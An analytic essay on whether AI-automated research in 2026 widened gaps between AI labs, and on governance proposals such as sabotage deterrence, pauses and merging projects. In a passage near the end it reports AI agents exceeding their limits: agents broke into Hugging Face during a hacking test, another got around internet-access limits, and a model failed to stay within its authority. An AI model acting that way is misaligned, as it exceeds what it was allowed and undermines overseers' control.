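By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were doing enough of the research at Anthropic and OpenAI that outsiders could start checking arguments about automated research against measurements. Automation widens the gap between a leader and its followers only if AI does much of the leader's research, this makes the research faster, and rivals speed up less. The evidence is fairly good on the first condition, contested on the second and thin on the third.

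### How much of the research AI was doing

Anthropic published an index of its own automation in September 2026. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the index rates research tasks on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (AI plays no part) to AL5 (AI works with no human involved). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of the work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

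The jump from 1% to 26% probably makes the underlying change look more sudden than it was. The index counts tasks that cross a threshold, so a modest improvement can move many tasks from "collaborates" to "leads" at once. AI was already doing a lot before February. *When AI Builds AI*, an expert workshop report (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), described AI systems in January as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements and that it is risky to let AI systems evaluate AI work.

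The index also measures shares of work, which don't translate directly into speed. If the tasks in a project followed one another and the 26% led by Claude took no time, the project would take 74% as long as before and go about 1.35 times as fast. If AI also halved the time for another 64% of the work, the project would take 42% as long and go about 2.4 times as fast. Both results fit Anthropic's figures, and the gain could be smaller than either if researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

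That same month, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a goal it had set a year earlier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that does clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. Until June, the agents' total running time had been shorter than the time people worked, but by mid-August OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

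eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure of 3.1 measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Eight hours that an agent spends on a dead end count as much as eight hours of useful work. The agents also still depended on people. By OpenAI's figures, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning remained a minimal part of what the agents wrote, and people still set the priorities and judged the results.

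Agents have done best when someone else has already decided what a good result looks like. On *CORE-Bench*, which tests whether a model can rerun a published paper's code and get the same results, the best systems went from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues set a harder test by giving agents open-ended research questions. The agents did the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they suggest that in mid-2026 agents lacked judgement about what counts as a finding. OpenAI's researchers had also kept that judgement for themselves.

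### Whether research had sped up

Anthropic's public statements about how much AI had sped up its research were cautious until the autumn. In August it published a document saying the speed-up was considerable but less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and although Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, it considered a true factor above two plausible. In September, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical report published with the model), Anthropic still found no sustained doubling. The card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement).

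On 5 November METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, gave a higher figure. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed study so far of how fast any one company is progressing. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

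Most of the numbers come from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which it calls the AECI.

| Estimate | Pace, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR, same data, other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR, with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
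| METR, overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

METR guessed, with a good deal of uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and everything else for about 0.2. METR thinks factors other than AI contributed to the acceleration of late 2025. It is more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

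METR gave little weight to Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes this as double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months before. METR called the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and individual productivity is not the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had similarly criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and how Anthropic had framed the questions. In the same review, METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up a lot before AI did all of it, which is roughly what METR later reported finding.

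The estimate of 1.9 has weaknesses too. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, which gave it a reason to look fast, though it also had reasons to look slow. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR thought the public report of August had, if anything, understated the acceleration.

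The case for an acceleration depends heavily on models that outsiders cannot use. METR's data included three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but had not released. The Haiku figure of 1.7 left out the newest of this data. thezvi, who believes there was an acceleration, concedes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace.

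In September, the technology writer Ramez Naam found no sign of acceleration in public data. His main argument, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, rests on his estimate that the loop by which better AI produces still better AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On the simplest reading, an improvement of 10 points now leads to another 1 or 2, which lead to a fraction of a point more, for a total of between 11 and 12.5. Cunningham and colleagues also concluded in September that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves.

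METR's finding doesn't refute this. A company can work at twice its old pace for years without ever reaching three times. To show that the loop sustains itself, METR would need to find the pace rising again with each generation, and a year with one change of slope is too short for that. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the argument of Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that progress has accelerated but still doubt an explosion, because each unit of progress has cost more than the last. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, by contrast, argues that AI research resembles mathematics, at which AI systems went from hopeless to extremely good in about three years, so the weakness at research that Naam sees in OpenAI's data may not last. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress within twelve months, but its view of the possible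 bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it has little confidence in that conclusion.

Paul Christiano, who in 2014 and 2018 gave the best-known arguments that AI progress would spread through the world, was among those who changed their forecasts after METR's report. thezvi reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. His warning is about losing control to AI systems, which several evenly matched companies could bring about as easily as one, so it does not commit him to the single-leader view.

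### Whether anyone was pulling away

The table gives 1.9 for Anthropic's models and 1.4 when everyone's are included, but this difference doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic was faster than its rivals. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two other explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. METR also had no comparable access to the rivals' unreleased models.

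If Anthropic and OpenAI had been level in October 2025 and only Anthropic had sped up, to 1.9 times the usual 15 ECI points a year, then by a rough calculation Anthropic would have gained 28.5 points in twelve months and OpenAI 15, giving Anthropic a lead of 13.5. But in September 2026, Anthropic's best released model was two points behind OpenAI's. Anthropic may have had better unreleased models, and the AECI and the ECI are different scales, but a few months of unreleased work would be unlikely to explain so large a difference. It seems more likely that OpenAI had sped up too.

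The other leading companies also talked as if they were automating AI research. The blog post *2027*, by therandomarchivist, collects several of their statements. In October, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill", with researchers and models working together on the next models. Two weeks later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already helping the company train and release models faster. In November, according to the same post, OpenAI classified a new version of Astra as having "High" capability for AI self-improvement. Executives have an incentive to tell investors such things, and none of these statements comes with a measurement. Still, they make it less likely that Anthropic was alone in automating its research.

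If the three largest companies all speed up together, the time lags between them need not change, but the same lag would mean a larger gap in capability. A lag of two and a half months corresponds to about 3 ECI points at the old pace and about 6 at 1.9 times that pace. Companies further back, whose own research has not sped up, are most at risk of falling further behind.

In March 2026, Stanford HAI (2026) published the best-known comparison of the wider field, reporting that four companies were within 25 points of one another on Arena, which scores models by user votes. The last column converts the scores into votes with the formula used earlier for Chatbot Arena.

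| Company | Arena score, March 2026 | Share of votes Anthropic would win against it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,503 | – |
| xAI | 1,495 | 51% |
| Google | 1,494 | 51% |
| OpenAI | 1,481 | 53% |
| Alibaba | 1,449 | 58% |
| DeepSeek | 1,424 | 61% |

These figures are more useful as a baseline than as a test of what automated research did to the gaps, because Claude had led less than 1% of Anthropic's research only a month before. They also don't reliably show which lab was ahead. OpenAI led the ECI that month but is fourth here, and xAI is second here even though a model it released in April scored slightly below the eight-month-old GPT-5 on the ECI. One gap in the voting data had widened. Stanford HAI found that the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 3.3%, up from 0.5% in August 2024. That lead is nearly 50 points, enough for the closed model to win about 57% of votes. But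 the gap had reopened during 2025, so automated research of the kind Anthropic's index measures can't have been the main reason.

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* argues that a small group of labs had already broken away, that Meta and xAI had fallen out of contention, and that even Google, with its huge resources, seemed unable to keep up. xAI was losing important staff and had so little use for its Colossus 1 data centre that it was handing it over to Anthropic. In an informal survey of preferred AI coding tools, fewer than 1% of respondents chose Gemini. In "Lossy self-improvement", Nathan Lambert also sees two or three labs consolidating their position.

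The coding survey is informal, but it may matter more than that suggests, because coding agents are the main tool these companies have used to speed up their research. A company whose own agents are second-rate loses some of the speed-up or has to buy it from a competitor. But a preference for one coding tool over another does not measure the models' general ability, on which Google had twice led the ECI in 2025. It is therefore doubtful that a leading group has pulled away from Google, and the argument that one has pulled away from Meta and xAI is stronger.

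For those two, the timing counts against automation as the cause. xAI slipped back between July 2025 and April 2026, mostly while Claude was still leading less than 1% of the research at Anthropic. Departing staff and wasted compute are enough to explain xAI's decline. A gap can also widen when a follower gives up its chips to a leader, as in the transfer of Colossus 1, because this slows the follower and speeds up the leader.

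The Chinese developers are the more interesting test, because they were still improving quickly with a tenth of the compute, and Forethought's guesses implied that automated research would leave such companies behind. If the frontier's pace had doubled and theirs had not, they would have fallen about 15 points further behind in a year. There was no sign of such a collapse. The average gap between open and closed models grew only from 7 points to 8 in the first five months of 2026, and in October the lag in hacking skill was still within the range AISI had found in July. These followers had their own coding agents, and if Anthropic's allegation about Alibaba is right, some had also used Claude to help with their research.

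### Other explanations for the same pattern

Even a clear gap would have been hard to attribute to automated research. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists several possible causes of the apparent jump at Claude Mythos that would have looked the same on a chart. One is that Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and caught up. A company that starts 5 points behind the frontier and catches up in a year gains 20 points while the frontier gains 15, so it appears to improve 1.33 times as fast even if nobody's research has sped up. That alone would reach the bottom of METR's plausible range. It could hardly explain a rate 1.9 times as fast, because Anthropic would have had to start 13.5 points behind, or almost eleven months of progress.

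Todd also suggested a one-off increase in compute as an explanation. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times larger, and a company can't multiply the size of its models by five every few months. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which makes this explanation less likely for the year as a whole. That finding doesn't cover compute for experiments. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI notes that its supply of compute also grew significantly over that period. It can't say how much of the increase came from the agents and how much from more chips per researcher.

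Garicano and Imas's point about rising costs suggests that a small group of companies could pull ahead however its members do their research. If each advance costs more than the last, fewer companies can afford the next one. The result would look much like the consolidation Lambert describes. Comparing companies with similar budgets and different degrees of automation could help separate the effect of rising costs from that of automation, but only Anthropic has published an index, and OpenAI measures different things.

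Release dates also add noise. A company that finishes a model in July but releases it in November appears to make no progress for four months and then a lot at once. Pauses have the same effect, and OpenAI paused some of its training for safety reasons in the summer of 2026. It found that when it restricted work on Astra, researchers moved most of the freed compute to other models, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much a pause slows a company down.

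The period is also too short to detect a difference in the companies' speeds, given how imprecise the scores are. Suppose that one leading company now works at twice the old pace and another at one and a half times. They would drift apart by 7.5 ECI points a year, or less than 4 points over the six months in which Claude's share rose from 1% to 26%. The confidence interval around a single leading model's score is about 12 points wide. A difference in speed that would matter a great deal over five years could therefore stay hidden for more than a year, especially with each company's best models unreleased, so the close scores of September 2026 can't rule one out.

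Anthropic's redactions concern the quantity that matters most in Kokotajlo's retraction, the share of a leader's progress that comes from discoveries its rivals don't have. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is very close to what Kokotajlo predicted in 2019, that leading companies would go quiet about their best work. OpenAI also hid its methods for o1, but it lost its advantage within months because its rivals were already working on the same idea. Whether Anthropic's secrets will last longer depends on whether OpenAI and Google have made the same discoveries. METR has seen Anthropic's evidence but isn't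 free to publish it.

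## What governance proposals assume about the gap

Governments and AI companies have to choose policies before anyone knows whether Anthropic or a rival can turn its secrets into a lasting lead, so their proposals depend on a guess about how large the gap will be. Some proposals assume that two or more powers will stay close enough to restrain one another. Others work only if the leader is far enough ahead to slow down without being overtaken.

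### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), is the best-known proposal that relies on several powers. They expect states to sabotage any rival that seems about to gain sole control of superintelligence. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from trying. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

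Under MAIM, a state watches its rivals' AI projects, at first mostly through spies, and makes clear what it won't tolerate. Hendrycks's main example is a "recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no people involved. If a rival began one, the state would first covertly sabotage its training runs. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI. Escalating gradually gives the rival several chances to back down.

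Under MAIM, states act before the feared weapon exists, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They think AI projects are easy targets for now because frontier data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years.

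According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such a standoff may arise by default, but it is stable only if each side can see what the others are doing and sabotage it. A country can do both without good AI of its own. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it can't otherwise compete in AI.

MAIM requires any gap between rivals' models to open slowly enough for the others to notice and respond, but it doesn't require the models to be equally good. Delaney thinks it suits a takeoff that lasts months to years. In a faster one, China might not notice in time, and in a slower one, the United States might never gain a decisive lead, so there would be nothing to prevent. He adds that if China is confident of catching up quickly, it has no need to risk a war. China has some grounds for that confidence,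 since its best models trailed the American ones by about seven months on average. While the gap stays that short, China has little reason to carry out the threat.

Delaney puts a rough number on the whole idea. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down:

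0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

These are personal guesses, but they show how much the conclusion depends on the gap. If China's record of catching up lowered the second number to 40%, the result would fall to about 17%.

The most damaging criticism is that rivals could not tell when someone had crossed the red line and could not stop them from crossing it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that the inspection plan is circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to win the right to inspect each other's projects, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat.

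Measurements from 2026 support this criticism. Even after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR could give only a wide range for how much the company's pace had risen. A foreign spy agency would have to make the same judgment faster and with less information. A company could also gain a good deal of ground without crossing the red line. Anthropic rated none of its research as fully automated in August, yet by METR's estimate its progress had roughly doubled by the autumn.

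In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold cites DeepSeek-R1 as an example of how counting chips and data centres can miss an advance in algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them. But DeepSeek had published its training method early in 2024 and its base model a month before R1, so the officials may not have been paying attention. A project that concealed its work would be harder to detect than DeepSeek's.

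Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have recursive self-improvement taking months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that a vague threat can still deter. For example, nobody knows exactly how severe a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold.

The objection that sabotage only delays a developer is harder to answer. A developer whose training run has been corrupted can go back to an earlier saved copy. According to MIRI's essay, Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably reached only 11% of those it could have damaged. In war games about AI, the two sides usually slowed each other's progress without halting it. A few months' delay may not deter a state that thinks it can win permanent dominance.

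A delay might still be enough to prevent a single-leader outcome. If China trails by seven months and its sabotage delays the United States by seven months, the two are level, however fast the field is moving, provided the attack comes before the leader has used its advantage. The follower would have to repeat the attack each time the leader pulled ahead, and if both sides sabotaged each other equally, the lag would not change.

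If the gap widens quickly, deterrence will become harder to achieve as states come to want it more. The leader's AI may be good at defending data centres against hackers, and if cyberattacks stop working, states would have to rely on missiles, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider dangerously unstable. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) also does nothing to preserve parity between companies in the same country, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, because they can't threaten each other with military strikes.

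### Two arguments that racing defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against an American race to superintelligence on its supporters' own terms. These supporters assume that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If both assumptions are true, Katzke and Futerman argue, rivals have good reason to attack the project before it finishes. The leader might also lose control of a system able to defeat the world's armies. If it kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own country that the country had over its rivals.

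The argument against racing depends on how the gap develops. Its proponents say that if AI improves gradually, other states will keep up and nobody will gain a decisive advantage, so there is nothing to win by racing. Only an extremely rapid jump would give one state that advantage, and such a jump would also be the hardest to control. The record of 2022 to 2025 fits the gradual case but doesn't rule out a later jump.

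They compare the choice facing two states to a *trust dilemma*, a game in which each player would rather cooperate but will defect if it expects the other to. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a state thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will hold back:

expected value of holding back = 10*p*

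expected value of racing = 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. On these numbers, even a quite poor inspection system could be enough to make it the better choice.

The result depends on the value of racing alone. If that were 9 instead of 2, each state would need to be more than 50% sure that the other would hold back. If it were above 10, racing would be better whatever the other did, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think a value that high is mistaken, because of the dangers to the winner. But a government that trusted its engineers to control the system might disagree, especially if it was far ahead and expected to finish before anyone could interfere. A wide gap therefore makes restraint harder to agree on.

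Hendrycks and Khoja object that wary rivals won't accept a voluntary halt without a reliable way to detect and stop cheating. Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and would look different from civilian AI work. They concede in a note that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make inspection harder.

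The record casts doubt on the assumptions that a project trying to overtake every other lab would need a very large amount of compute and that it would look different from civilian AI. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came close to GPT-5 with about a seventh of GPT-5's estimated compute, although overtaking everyone would take more compute than catching up. The evidence against the second assumption is stronger. Anthropic and OpenAI are automating their research largely with the kind of coding agents they sell to customers. An inspector at a data centre would find the same models on the same chips in either case, and would have to learn what the models were working on to tell the difference.

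Abiri makes a related case against dropping safety rules in order to win. He says that anyone who favours this must believe that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that the rules cost enough time to matter, and that getting there first brings more security than it destroys. Against the belief in lasting leads, he cites Stanford's figures for how far the best American models were ahead of the best Chinese ones:

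| Measure | Around the end of 2023 | A year or so later |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 17.5 points | 0.3 points |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 24.3 points | 1.6 points |

The last two rows exaggerate the convergence, because by the end of 2024 the best models were close to the maximum score. But the lags in months also support him. No American lead over China since 2023 lasted much more than a year, and most were far shorter.

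Abiri concedes that his argument would fail if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, because sacrificing safety rules might then be rational. Hendrycks and Khoja think a lead of a few months could be enough once AI research is automated. Abiri answers that the winner of a careless race would not keep its lead, because rivals would steal or copy the model.

Even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right, dropping a rule saves only the time spent complying with it. If safety testing adds six weeks to each release, abandoning it puts a company six weeks further ahead. At the recent pace, that is under two points on the ECI, a gain that would hardly justify giving up safety tests. At ten times that pace, it would be about 17 points. Abiri's argument is therefore strong for the models of the past few years but much weaker for the period that worries his opponents.

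### Spending a lead on caution

Other plans depend on a project having time to spare. A leader that is six months ahead can spend up to six months testing a model, fixing its faults or simply waiting, without falling behind its nearest rival. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that going faster now could make a race less reckless later, if the leader keeps its lead and uses it to slow down between human-level AI and superintelligence, when caution matters most.

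How cautious a leader can be depends on its lead in months, while its power over others depends more on the capability gap. A leader four months ahead can pause for at most four months before its rival catches up, however fast the field is moving. Even a leader strong enough to dominate its rivals could therefore feel unable to pause.

The lags measured in 2025 and 2026 suggest how long a leader could stop and whom it would need to persuade to stop too:

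| Length of the pause | Whose agreement the leader needs to avoid losing its place |
|---|---|
| Up to about 2½ months | nobody's |
| From there to 6 or 8 months | the other leading American companies |
| Longer | the best Chinese developers as well |

These limits are approximate. A follower that learns from the leader's models would slow down if the leader stopped releasing them, which would give the leader more time. A leader with a smaller advantage than average has less time. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI was only about seven weeks ahead of Anthropic on the ECI.

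Anthropic had promised to stop developing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

On public scores, Anthropic has seldom had such a lead. OpenAI was ahead on the ECI when the new policy took effect, and Anthropic's longest time in front, in 2024, was 84 days. A promise that applies only to a clear leader would have applied to Anthropic for a few months at most in three years. Anthropic can defend the change by arguing that a careful company that stops alone may just hand the lead to a less careful one, but every company in a close race can argue the same. If Anthropic did pull further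 ahead, the case for a pause would return just as the competitors able to put pressure on the company fell behind.

OpenAI then showed that a company can pause training without much of a lead. In July 2026, a large group of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts open-weight models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, after another agent got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within the limits of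 its authority, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

These pauses count against the idea that a close race makes caution impossible, but they didn't set the labs back much. At the usual pace of progress, a complete stop of two weeks loses a lab about 0.6 ECI points, well under the two points that separated OpenAI from Anthropic, and OpenAI could use much of the freed computing power on other models. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, so OpenAI lost less ground than if it had stopped alone. OpenAI was also reacting to break-ins that had already happened, and nobody has yet paused for six months because of a danger that was still theoretical.

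In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei tried to make longer delays feasible. He proposed that AI companies first take in outside evaluators, that the industry then coordinate its pace, and that governments then cooperate. The last two steps correspond to the longer pauses in the table, which the leader can take without losing its lead only if American competitors and then Chinese ones slow down too. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* reports that Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match this commitment.

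Evaluators would give players in a trust dilemma a reason to believe that the others are holding back, which they otherwise lack. According to research cited by Katzke and Futerman, arms-control treaties are rare because an inspection has to show that a state is complying without giving away secrets the state depends on. Anthropic faced the same problem when it redacted METR's report.

Agreement on the harder steps was still far off that autumn. Days after the essay appeared, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested the industry didn't need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Later that month, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*.

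An agreement to slow down also tends to preserve whatever gap exists when the parties sign it. Companies that are nearly level give up little by signing. A company or country far behind would be agreeing to stay behind, and a leader far ahead could pause without an agreement. If the gap is going to widen, the best time for such an agreement is before it does.

### Merging projects

Governments could also end parity by decree. In 2024 the commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended funding a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop human-level AI. One way to do this would be to merge the leading Western projects.

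If the US government merged OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI work, the leader's nearest competitor would be a Chinese company six to eight months behind, instead of another American company two or three months behind. The lead would more than double without any technical advance, and the combined project would have all three companies' chips. The technical record can't rule this out, because it covers only a period when the companies were separate.

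The usual argument for merging is that a larger lead would give the merged project more time for caution. Forethought doubts that the lead would grow as much as it seems. China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the Americans down by blockading Taiwan, where most of the best chips are made. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and might innovate less. And if the government had created it to beat China, its leaders might find it politically harder to stop at the dangerous moment, even with a large lead.

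A merger's effect on theft is also unclear. A single project would have fewer systems to secure and could call on the government's best defences. But it would be a more valuable target, and China might attack it earlier and harder. Forethought expects a merger to do more to stop weaker thieves than China.

Forethought is more confident that merging would concentrate power. Competing companies have to sell good models to stay in business, so their customers get access to powerful AI. A single project could keep its best model to itself without losing customers to a rival. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to notice if its managers had trained the model to be secretly loyal to them, and the government would be more closely tied to the only organisation that could challenge it. Forethought suggests protections, such as licensing many companies to adapt and sell the project's models. But the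 government could cancel these rules, whereas competition forces companies to keep selling their models.

Forethought's researchers guess that merging would do more harm than good. They describe their note as rough and say that nobody should be very confident that merging would be good. If automated research would produce a single leader anyway, merging would do less harm, because much of the concentration would happen without it. If parity would otherwise last, a merger would create a single leader, an outcome the record suggests is avoidable.

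### Parity is a different thing from safety

The close race is some evidence that nobody will dominate, but little evidence that everyone will be safer as a result. People who take comfort from the race often combine the two claims, yet the speed with which followers catch up is partly evidence against the claim about safety. Hendrycks and colleagues warn separately that one state could upset the balance of power and that the spread of AI systems skilled in hacking and virology would make it easier for small groups to cause a catastrophe.

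When the lag is short, a dangerous capability soon spreads from one lab to several. In mid-2026, open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking skill by four to seven months. At that lag, a new attack method that only one careful company's model could carry out in January might be available to anyone by summer. Abiri notes that a company can monitor, update or withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall one that people have downloaded. Users can also cheaply train away a downloaded model's safeguards.

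Limits on a single developer therefore buy time rather than lasting protection:

time before anyone can use a capability = time the leader restricts it + time until an open model matches it after that

If Anthropic keeps a model from the public for three months, and an open-weight developer matches it seven months after Anthropic first had it, the restriction covers only three of those seven months. During the other four, protection depends on whether Anthropic's safeguards work once it sells the model. Even the three months of restriction may achieve little if OpenAI sells a similar model in the meantime, as it did within weeks of Mythos Preview with a model that was similar in some respects.

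Software companies can still use the time to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tools. But customers have to install the fixes before attackers can work backwards from them, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. A few months would help less against biological weapons, because vaccines and protective equipment take longer to make and distribute than software updates.

A wider capability gap would not necessarily slow the spread of dangerous capabilities either. If automated research speeds up the whole field while open-weight developers stay six months behind, each dangerous capability still reaches the public six months after the leader has it, but by then the leader is much further ahead than it would be today. The world could have one company or state strong enough to dominate the others, and many small groups able to do serious damage. The leader could perhaps protect everyone else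 from those groups, and governments frightened of them might give it the authority to try.
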